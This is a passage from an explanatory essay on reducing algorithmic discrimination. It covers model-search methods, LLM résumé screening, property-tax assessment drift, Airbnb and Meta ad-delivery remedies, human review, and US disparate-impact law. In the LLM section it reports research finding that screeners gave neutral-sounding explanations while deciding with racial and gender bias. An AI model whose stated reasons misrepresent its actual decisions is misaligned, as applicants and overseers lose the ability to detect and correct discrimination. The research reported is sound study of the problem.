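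Laufer and colleagues also examine two excuses a developer might offer. One is that no equally good model has a smaller gap. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of qualified people it selects minus the share of unqualified people it selects, with the second share weighted by how much the firm minds such mistakes. A perfect screener would advance 400 people from group A and 240 from group B, and would score 1 if the employer weighted both shares equally. To equalise the selection rates with the least loss of usefulness, it would add 160 unqualified people from group B. That is 11.8% of the 1,360 unqualified applicants, so its score would fall to about 0.88. Version 1 selects 70% of qualified applicants and 2.4% of unqualified ones, so it scores only 0.68. In principle, a more useful screener with no gap could replace it. The excuse works only for models that are already close to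 perfect, which few hiring tools are.

Laufer and colleagues partly answer the other excuse, that searching takes too long. They prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case, but also that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. Real firms have only samples, so this result about computation doesn't guarantee that an ordinary developer will find a good alternative.

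Their experiments are a better guide to ordinary practice. They retrained common models on resampled data or with different random starting points. They then compared up to 100 versions at a time on a separate set of data, kept the one with the smallest gap, and checked it on a third set. In census data on income, every variant of the search reduced the gap, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Usefulness also improved with random forest models but fell with logistic regression. In a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

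The search required no new data, and the resulting model could be used without knowing anyone's group, but the gains were modest. In the census data, the model that looked least discriminatory was in fact the least discriminatory of those considered between 30% and 73% of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to punish a firm for rejecting a model that later proves fairer, because an honest search will often reject such a model.

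### Language models that read applications

A developer that builds a screener on a large language model usually can't reweigh its training data, which another company chose. It can write instructions. Earlier researchers had found that a sentence telling the model to ignore race and sex was enough to remove most bias in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this held up under more realistic conditions. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.)

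Karvonen and Marks gave commercial and open models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The models showed little bias in the simple version of the task. Then they added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

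Removing names wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models still treated candidates differently depending on whether the college was historically Black, such as Morehouse, or mostly white, such as Emory. Asking for explanations didn't help either, because the explanations sounded neutral even when the decisions were biased.

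Karvonen and Marks's remedy changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They ran each open model on invented scenarios that differed in a person's race or sex and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, roughly a scale on which the activations vary with race or sex. Suppose texts about Black people average 3 on this scale and texts about white people average 1. While the model reads a real application, the method moves the activations to the midpoint, 2, and leaves them otherwise unchanged. A simpler approach, setting the position on the scale to zero, stopped some models from giving valid answers.

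The edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them, although the researchers had calculated the directions from invented scenarios rather than résumés. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges. The models lost some general ability. On a broad test of knowledge, two of them lost less than 0.5%, and the Gemma-3 models lost 1% to 3.7%.

This is the most promising result on language models here, but a developer can use the method only with access to the model's activations, as with an open model. A customer renting a closed model is limited to instructions unless the vendor makes the change. The method also works by removing the model's representation of who the applicant is, so it helps only if that representation causes the gap. If a model ranks people with unpaid internships higher, and fewer people in group B could afford them, the gap would remain.

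The models in the experiment are well over a year old, but the 2026 audits of newer models, including the one by Gao and colleagues, found some of the same patterns. A developer should therefore test a debiased model with the advertisements and instructions that its customers actually use.

### Fairness can change after the fix

A developer may get the ratio right at release and find it wrong a year later. *Fairness Drift*, the November 2026 paper on how a market can make an unchanged algorithm look biased, takes its evidence from property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county taxes homeowners based on its estimate of what their homes are worth. For years it overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so poorer owners paid a higher rate. Then a new assessor replaced simple formulas and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and more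 detailed data. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so the new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

In Chicago, the model removed about half of the unfairness in home assessments. The assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by 19.4%, or $39,000, relative to that of a home worth about $543,000. This would save the owner of the cheaper home roughly $660 a year in tax. The typical error in assessments fell from 40% to 28%. Better prediction reduced the unfairness without an added fairness constraint, because the old formulas had pulled every estimate towards the local average.

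In the suburbs, the same model did not help owners of cheaper homes. The old values in the northern suburbs were already fairly accurate. Those in the southern suburbs had been as unfair as Chicago's in 2017, but over the next five years prices nearly doubled in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive ones. Because the county's values stayed fixed between revaluations, cheap homes became less overvalued without any change to the model. The boom then stalled in 2023, just as the new model came into use. Its estimates were based on the earlier rise, so they were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

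The model would have looked successful to an auditor who checked only Chicago and useless to one who checked only the southern suburbs. The comparison between areas isn't a randomised experiment, and the Chicago estimate is less certain under the paper's strictest statistical test. But values in the southern suburbs became fairer before any revaluation, so the model can't have caused that improvement. The paper recommends timing audits by market movements rather than the calendar. Unlike a tax roll, the screener scores each applicant afresh, but its weights and cut-offs come from past applicants. A developer should recalculate them after a recession or a wave of layoffs changes who applies.

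### What debiasing leaves alone

Critics object that debiasing corrects a statistic while the inequality that produced it continues. Adjusting weights and cut-offs can put more people from a disadvantaged group on a shortlist, but it can't give them the schooling or experience they missed, or stop a recruiter from ignoring the shortlist.

The objection is right about the source of much of the gap, but working on the model can still help locate the cause. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* argues that an algorithm lets people break a disparity down by source: the outcome it predicts, the information it receives, the examples it learned from, and differences between groups that arose before anyone applied. Suppose the developer retrains the screener to predict job performance after a year instead of recruiters' approval, and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Most of the gap then came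 from the choice of target, which the developer controls. If the ratio stays near 0.6, the cause may lie in the inputs, in biased performance reviews or in unequal training, and reweighing may only hide it.

The same paper gives an example in which better prediction could help disadvantaged groups without debiasing. In New York, an algorithm that ranked arrested people by risk could in principle have allowed judges to jail 42% fewer of them before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates and would have gained most. A city could instead use the better predictions to jail as many people as before and reduce crime, so the benefit to those groups depends on a decision outside the model.

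### When a fix counts as disparate treatment

Most debiasing methods require data on people's groups, and American courts are suspicious of decisions that take group into account. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, warns that courts could permit biased algorithms and condemn the methods designed to correct them. She traces the problem to two principles. Under anti-classification, treating people differently by race or sex is wrong whatever the purpose. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking notice of who belongs to them. Using separate cut-offs for different groups violates anti-classification but may serve anti-subordination.

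The legal risk grows as group membership affects individual decisions more directly. Measuring selection rates is fairly safe because it treats nobody differently, and so is choosing the less discriminatory of two models when neither uses group as an input. Reweighing is harder to classify, because the developer uses group to build the screener but the screener applies one rule to everyone. Separate cut-offs are the riskiest, because two applicants with the same score can get different answers based on their group. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests by race or sex. After *Ricci v. DeStefano*, correcting a model before it scores real applicants is also safer than adjusting their scores afterwards.

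Leaving group membership out of a model can also preserve a bias that the model could otherwise correct. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm with data on race can detect that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions to match. But group data doesn't always help the disadvantaged group, as Coots and colleagues' estimates for Black loan applicants showed.

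Fear of liability can discourage companies from checking for bias even where no court has ruled. Xiang reports that many avoid collecting the data they would need, because a record of people's race might later be used against the companies. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have strengthened this incentive by shielding housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used neither protected traits nor close substitutes for them. The department dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020.

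Xiang's own solution relies on causation. The statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected trait, so she proposes that courts ask whether a developer used group data to cancel an effect of race or to add one. That test would let a developer raise a prediction to offset biased letters, but not mark people down for their race. But the developer would need evidence of how race affected the data, and machine-learning models mostly find correlations. The résumé screener's developer would have to show how much of the gap between 30% and 18% came from the recruiters' prejudice, and the recruiters' records contain only whom they advanced and whom they rejected.

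## Designing products so that discrimination is harder

Even a well-debiased model passes its output to people, who may misuse or ignore it. Product design changes what those people see, when they see it and what they can do, without changing the model. The résumé screener's developer could hide applicants' names from recruiters, or hold back each score until the recruiter has written down her own opinion. It could also remove the button that rejects 500 applicants at once. In Lessig's scheme, these are all changes to architecture. They apply the same rule to every applicant, so they carry less legal risk than separate cut-offs for each group.

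### Airbnb's names and photos

On the rental site Airbnb, hosts decide whether to accept a guest, and the site controls what they know about the guest beforehand. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) tested whether a guest's name affected how hosts responded. In July 2015 they created 20 guest accounts that were identical except for the name. Half had distinctively Black names and half distinctively white ones, and none had a photo. They used the accounts to ask about 6,400 hosts in five American cities whether a place was free on a weekend eight weeks away.

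Hosts accepted about 50% of the guests with white names and 42% of those with Black names. The gap was similar for cheap and expensive listings, for rooms in a shared home and entire homes, and for hosts with one property or several. The gap was about 9 percentage points among hosts with no recent review from a Black guest and about 4 points among hosts with one, though the sample was too small to distinguish the 4-point gap from zero. The names may also have suggested social class, so race might not explain the whole gap.

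Edelman and colleagues estimated that a typical host lost $65 to $100 in revenue by rejecting a guest, because the place often stayed empty. Yet hosts with several properties discriminated as much as other hosts, even though they might be expected to care most about revenue.

Edelman and colleagues blamed Airbnb's design for discrimination by hosts. A hotel's booking page accepts anyone who pays, whereas Airbnb let hosts vet guests before accepting them. The researchers suggested replacing guests' names with pseudonyms, or expanding Instant Book, a feature that lets guests reserve a place without the host's approval.

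An early version of the paper circulated in January 2016. That spring, Black travellers described their rejections under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, and one guest sued the company. According to Edelman and colleagues, Airbnb had repeatedly ignored earlier allegations. This time it hired advisers, including the former attorney general Eric Holder, and in September 2016 it announced more Instant Book listings, a stronger non-discrimination policy and experiments with less prominent photos. Fortune (2016) reported that by December guests could book a million listings instantly, a third of the total. In 2018 Airbnb began hiding a guest's photo until the host had accepted the booking.

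Names stayed visible, although the experiment had produced its gap by varying only names. In 2022, Airbnb began showing hosts only the initials of guests from Oregon until the host confirmed a booking, but it did so under a lawsuit settlement.

### What Airbnb measured afterwards

Airbnb set up Project Lighthouse in 2020, with advice from civil rights groups, to measure racial gaps on its site. Fortune (2022) reports that the company assigned each guest a perceived race based on first name and profile photo, then calculated how often guests who clicked "Reserve" got the booking.

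| What was measured | Who measured it | Black guests | White guests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries accepted, 2015 | Independent researchers | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| Bookings completed, 2021 | Airbnb | 91.4% | 94.1% | 2.7 points |
| Bookings completed, 2023 | Airbnb | 94.8% | 96.2% | 1.4 points |

The table's 8-point and 1.4-point gaps can't be compared directly because they cover different kinds of guests and bookings. The researchers' accounts were new, had no reviews and always needed the host's approval. Airbnb's figures cover real guests, many with good reviews, and include Instant Book reservations, which made up the majority by 2021. They also count it as a success when a Black guest who has learned to avoid hosts who screen people books instantly somewhere else.

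The two company figures are comparable with each other and, if accurate, show a real improvement, though its size depends on the measure. The gap in success rates nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The ratio of failure rates fell much less, from 1.46 in 2021 (8.6% for Black guests against 5.9% for white guests) to 1.37 in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). The four-fifths rule would not have flagged the disparity at any point, since even the 2015 experiment gives a success-rate ratio of 0.84, above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

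Airbnb estimated that hiding photos narrowed the gap in booking success rates between Black and white guests by less than half a percentage point, only about a fifth of the gap at the time. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) attributes the later improvement partly to changes to Instant Book. Some hosts had allowed instant booking only for guests recommended by every previous host, and the company relaxed that standard. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Neither change depended on guests' race, and success rates rose for every group.

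Instant Book is limited as a remedy because hosts choose whether to offer it. A host who wants to turn away Black guests can keep approving requests by hand, and the hosts who switch may be mostly those who would have accepted everyone.

Independent research supports another part of Airbnb's plan, helping guests collect reviews. In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (2020), Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang report field experiments in which hosts accepted guests with white names 19 percentage points more often than guests with Black names when neither had reviews. When guests had a single positive review, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the discrimination was statistical, with hosts using race to guess at information that a review would have provided. However, Airbnb found that Black guests had fewer reviews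 than white guests, so relying on reviews can also preserve the gap in acceptance until Black guests catch up.

Outsiders can't easily check Airbnb's own numbers. In 2015, the company shut down Edelman and colleagues' test accounts before they had reached the 10,000 hosts they wanted. In September 2026, its anti-discrimination page, *2024 update*, still listed the 2024 report as the latest.

### Facebook's advertisements

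In 2016, journalists found that Facebook's menu for choosing an audience let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a category that Facebook inferred from users' behaviour. Katyal recounts that Facebook first defended the category as a way to make advertisements more relevant, then three months later withdrew it for housing, credit and employment advertisements. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint that employers were still showing job advertisements only to men, using another Facebook tool.

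In a March 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to limit how advertisers could target housing, job and credit advertisements. *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for advertisers from Facebook's parent company, Meta, still set out such limits in May 2026. An American employer can't choose an audience by sex, age or postcode, and must include everyone within at least 15 miles of any place it selects.

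Restricting the menu addresses only the advertiser's choices. Facebook also decides which members of the chosen audience see an advertisement, and Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues examined that step in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought job advertisements with identical targeting and budgets. The audience they reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

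Part of the cause was Facebook's automated reading of the pictures. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read them. Delivery remained skewed, so users' reactions to the pictures can't explain the skew. An employer who wanted a mixed pool of applicants could do little about this, and ProPublica interviewed advertisers who were surprised to learn they had been unable to reach a diverse audience.

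### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

Meta changed its ad delivery system because of a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government accused the company of discriminating in housing advertisements, and Meta settled the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, the terms included a new delivery system and a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta admitted no liability.

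Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the result, called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It starts from the eligible audience, meaning the active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. VRS calculates each group's share of all the advertisements that this audience saw in the past 30 days, then compares it with the group's share of the views of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

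variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience's views − group's share of this advertisement's views|

Suppose men and women in the eligible audience each account for 50% of views, but an ad for a rental flat gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points, so a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to eliminate it.

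VRS moves them by changing bids. Every time a user opens the app, advertisements compete for the space in an automatic auction, and each gets a score:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.01. Meta's model estimates a 3% chance that one user will click and a 2% chance that another will, so the advertisement's total score is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for the first user and 0.05 for the second. If a rival advertisement scores 0.06 for both, only the first user sees the flat. When the audience has too few people like the second user, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) might multiply the bid for that user by 1.3, without changing the model's estimates of who will click. The score for the second user becomes 2.6 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.062, which is enough to beat the rival.

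Meta knows most users' sex because they state it. It doesn't ask for race, so it estimates the racial mix of an audience from surnames and postcodes. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, adds that Meta works with group totals and protects against identifying individuals. The part of VRS that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but never the user's sex or race. It has learned which adjustments tend to shrink the gap. This presumably works because the summary contains proxies for group membership, the same kind of information that can skew delivery.

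### Did the system help?

The settlement set targets for housing advertisements. Among those with at least 1,000 views, for example, 91.7% had to have a variance by sex of no more than 10 points, and 81% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. But Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, which recalculates the variance from totals Meta supplies and does not run its own advertisements.

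Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one of each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. None of the advertisements was for housing, because Facebook may reject housing advertisements that lack the label. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 points without VRS and below 10 with it. Variance by sex was lower to begin with, at under 5 points for 15 of the 18 advertisements without VRS.

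The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the advertisements with VRS switched on. This is somewhat circular, since those advertisements will naturally fall close to their own average. But the change in audience doesn't depend on the estimate. The audience for one hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

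Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements in October 2023. When Imana and colleagues labelled the same hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, its audience was still 55–60% Black, closer to the result with no correction. They tested only one advertisement this way, on three audiences. Even so, Meta used the same system in all three markets, and it worked well only where a court could enforce the targets.

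Even for housing, an advertisement can meet the target without giving more people a chance at a home. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. It also counts large and small advertisements equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If views of housing advertisements are similarly concentrated, Meta could leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the target for 81% of advertisements, though there is no evidence that it did so.

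VRS also raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%, and the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average. In four of six comparisons with the hair product, both groups saw less of it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, calls this "leveling down" and argues that no group benefits from it. That may be slightly too strong for a job advertisement, because a woman who sees it faces fewer male competitors. But a remedy that shrinks the audience for everyone is hard to defend when a better one exists. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advertisement's budget between groups reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost.

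Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, after which the settlement would no longer stop Meta from changing or dropping VRS, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Meta's guide for advertisers describes the limits on targeting but doesn't mention VRS.

### Hiding the group but leaving the proxies

If the résumé screener's developer hides applicants' names and photos, recruiters may still infer race from details such as a postcode or a role as treasurer of a Black students' association. Hiding those details too would give recruiters less information to judge applicants by, and it would not make the screener's own scores fairer. The developer could truthfully advertise "anonymous hiring" even if the screener had an impact ratio of 0.6, meaning that it selected applicants from one group at 60% of the rate for the most-selected group.

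Facebook tried a similar design. Its Lookalike tool took an advertiser's list of customers or employees and found other users who resembled them. After the 2019 settlement, housing, job and credit advertisers got a version called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored sex, age and other sensitive traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues compared the two tools and found that a skewed list could still produce a skewed audience. An employer with a mostly male staff, for example, could still get a mostly male audience. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing.

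Hiding candidates' identities can hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon describe an experiment in which the French public employment service removed names and addresses from the résumés it sent to a random half of participating employers. The employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview candidates from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods. The participating firms had volunteered, and they seem to have been unusually well disposed towards such candidates. When they could see that a candidate had a difficult background, they made allowances for a gap in employment or a weak qualification, which they couldn't do when the résumé was anonymous.

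Anonymity therefore helps most when recruiters are prejudiced and the rest of the file describes the applicant fairly. It may do harm when recruiters are sympathetic but the file reflects earlier disadvantage. The developer can't tell which situation it is in without measuring outcomes by group, so hiding group data from everyone would be a mistake. Airbnb hid photos from hosts but used them to estimate how Black guests fared. The screener could likewise withhold group data from recruiters and send it to a separate team that calculates selection rates.

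### A person who checks the recommendation

As a safeguard, many employers let a recruiter overrule the software's recommendations. This is appealing because it leaves a person responsible for each decision, but it protects applicants from discrimination only if the recruiter notices when recommendations are biased and is willing to overrule them.

Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Each time, participants saw five men's résumés and picked three for interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was less qualified, included to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union indicated race.

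In one experiment, participants chose between candidates first without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system, with 1,526 scenarios involving AI in total. They picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group, in up to 90% of cases when the bias was severe. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

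In this experiment, human review added no protection. People who had chosen fairly on their own chose unfairly once they saw a biased recommendation. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by agreeing with the software. A recruiter who will have to work with the person she picks may check more carefully, but she may also have hundreds of applications to read and little time for each.

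Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. This gain is useful but small compared with the effect of the AI's recommendations.

The design of the review screen might matter more than the reviewer's training. If the software shows the score first and asks for a reason only when a recruiter overrules it, agreeing is always less work. The developer could instead have the recruiter record a choice before seeing the score, then explain any change in either direction. The Washington experiment didn't test this design, but its participants chose fairly without AI, which is a reason to try it. This design would also record how often the software changed recruiters' minds, and for which group of candidates.

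### Governing people without telling them

Critics of regulation by design object that it controls people who never agreed to it and may not know about it. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* explains that a rule guides people's behaviour only if they can disobey it, and that someone who disobeys can argue about what the rule means or whether it is just. The driver of a golf cart whose satellite navigation stops it from leaving the path can't disobey, and so loses that chance to argue. An Airbnb host likewise can't break the rule against seeing a guest's photo before accepting.

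The objection has some force even when the aim is good. Congress banned racial discrimination by hotels in 1964 but exempted owners who let five rooms or fewer in the building where they live. Airbnb's design imposes a stricter policy on some of those owners, and no legislator voted for it. Companies could also use this power for worse ends. Facebook's delivery system showed men and women different job ads based on stereotypes for years before researchers proved it, and no user had agreed to that. Job seekers had little chance to complain because, as an ACLU lawyer quoted by Katyal said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

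Defenders reply that every product must have some design. Before 2018, Airbnb had already chosen to show hosts guests' faces, and that choice also affected guests without their consent. The company had long hidden email addresses and phone numbers so that people couldn't avoid its fees by arranging stays privately. A company that hides information to protect its revenue can't easily object that hiding photos to protect guests is intrusive.

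I find this reply persuasive about defaults, but it doesn't justify every restriction. A screener has to show recruiters either the score or the résumé first, so its developer must choose an order, but the developer doesn't have to stop recruiters from changing it. Legal theorists similarly distinguish technology that nudges people from technology that removes the alternative. The more completely a design removes a choice, the more its maker owes people an explanation and a way to challenge it.

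Disclosure would address much of the complaint about secrecy, and it needn't weaken the design, because hiding a photo works just as well when the host knows why it is missing. Airbnb announced its changes and published some results. Meta has published technical descriptions of VRS, but advertisers can't see how the system altered their bids or what that cost. Ebadolahi also argues that Meta releases too little data for a full independent audit.

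Users are harder to inform than advertisers, since nobody can list for them every advertisement they missed. The 2019 settlement included a partial remedy. According to Fortune (2019), Facebook agreed to let people search housing advertisements aimed at users anywhere in the country, including advertisements it would never have shown them. People looking for a flat can use this search without knowing how the delivery system works, but they have to know it exists.

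## What statute law supplies that the other levers do not

Meta's system for correcting who sees its advertisements worked well only for housing, the one market where a court could enforce targets. The evidence is limited, but it is consistent with a company trying harder when a judge can punish it for failing.

### Five tests for comparing levers

Compulsion isn't the only thing a statute might add. Five questions help to compare it with the other levers:

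1. Reach: can it change a firm that doesn't want to change?
2. Remedy: does it give anything to the person whom the decision harmed?
3. Speed: how soon can it change decisions?
4. Durability: how hard is it for a new manager or government to undo?
5. Authority: do the people who set the rule have a public mandate to settle disputes about values, such as how large a gap between groups is acceptable?

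| Lever | Reach | Remedy | Speed | Durability | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Weak | None | Slow to form | Managers can rewrite them | Weak |
| Outside audits | Only if customers care | None | Months | Fades without repeat audits | None |
| Market pressure | Only if bias costs money | None | Varies | Lasts while fairness pays | None |
| Government purchasing | Only firms that want the contract | Rare | Months | Until policy changes | Strong |
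| Technical standards | Only if buyers insist | None | Years to draft | Fairly good | Weak |
| Debiasing and product design | Only if the developer agrees | None | Weeks or months | Until the next update | None |
| Statute | Every firm it covers | Courts can order one | Years | Hard to repeal, easier to stop enforcing | Strong |

Statute differs most from the other levers in the remedies it provides. Suppose a city cancels its contract because the résumé screener has an impact ratio of 0.6. The developer loses money, but the 820 applicants from group B whom the screener rejected get nothing. Under Title VII, a court can order an employer to hire someone or pay lost wages, although it can't award punitive damages in a disparate impact case.

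Statute law is weakest on speed. The companies that *Gender Shades* named released new products within seven months, and most discrimination cases take longer than that to reach trial.

A legislature has the authority to choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates for everyone in its territory, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But legislators often leave the hardest questions open. Title VII lets an employer defend a disparity if the practice causing it is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity", but it defines neither phrase. Much of the current American dispute is about what those phrases mean.

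### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that Title VII covers disparate impact. The Court made such claims harder to win in 1989, and two years later Congress reversed part of that decision and wrote the doctrine into the statute. That provision remains law, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices in an internal memo to close every complaint that rested solely on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, according to 2LT's *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias* (2025), but without the agency's resources or its power to subpoena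 documents. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the EEOC took down its guidance on AI hiring tools and cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, whose analysis such cases need. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has also abandoned disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Justice Department set out the legal argument on 9 June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional. The argument starts from employers' incentives. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears liability for unequal results has a reason to make decisions by race. New Haven did so,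 in the Office's view, when it discarded its firefighters' exam. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office reasons that the government can't pressure employers into doing it either. Disparate impact can therefore survive only as a way to expose probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- The employer need show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related.
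- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that has a smaller gap and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

The first limit would probably defeat a claim about the invented screener. The employer could answer that reading 2,000 résumés by hand is slow and that software helps. The employer would hardly need to show that recruiters' approval, which the model predicts, is related to good work.

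The Office is right that a bare statistical test can tempt employers to hire by quota, and the Supreme Court expressed the same worry in 2015. But looking for probable intent works poorly for algorithms, because nobody may have intended the gap. The opinion also treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, yet it treats an employer's refusal to adopt a fairer and equally effective alternative as a sign of bad intent. A developer choosing between two equally accurate models therefore has reason to worry whether or not it picks the less discriminatory one.

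Stacey Young, a former senior attorney in the Justice Department's civil rights division, told JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) that requiring proof of intent contradicts Supreme Court precedent. That slightly overstates the department's opinion, which requires only circumstances that strongly suggest intent. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that private claims remain possible. The doctrine would be at greater risk if the Supreme Court adopted the constitutional argument, because Congress could not then restore it with an ordinary statute as it did in 1991.

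### The states' reply

Fourteen state attorneys general replied on 17 September 2026 with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They represent Massachusetts, Maryland, New York, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. They call disparate impact a longstanding and constitutional tool, and say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. They also name data collection as one way for organisations to check that their practices are fair, whereas a nervous employer might draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Justice Department. Like the June opinion, the guidance changes no statute, but it shows employers that state officials still intend to enforce the old rule.

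DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts four states that recently wrote disparate impact, the federal hiring guidelines or both into their own law. State statutes on AI differ sharply. National Law Review reports that since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating, with penalties of up to $70,000 per violation for repeat offenders. A Texas statute that took effect on the same day forbids only AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. With the same model and ratio, the screener could therefore break the law in Chicago but comply with the AI statute in Dallas.

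Federal politicians could still override state AI laws. Trump has issued an executive order challenging them, but Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the draft of the most comprehensive AI bill in Congress would let states keep regulating AI in employment.

### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the most ambitious American attempt to legislate against algorithmic discrimination. It gave developers and deployers a general duty of care to protect people from differential "treatment or impact", according to NAAG's *A Deep Dive into Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the Act also required them to manage risks and assess the impact of their systems, and that businesses complained these duties were too broad.

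Colorado never enforced its AI Act. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in court. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the Act over the summer either (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). In May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

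| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Required | Kept in a revised form |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Required | Kept in a narrower form |

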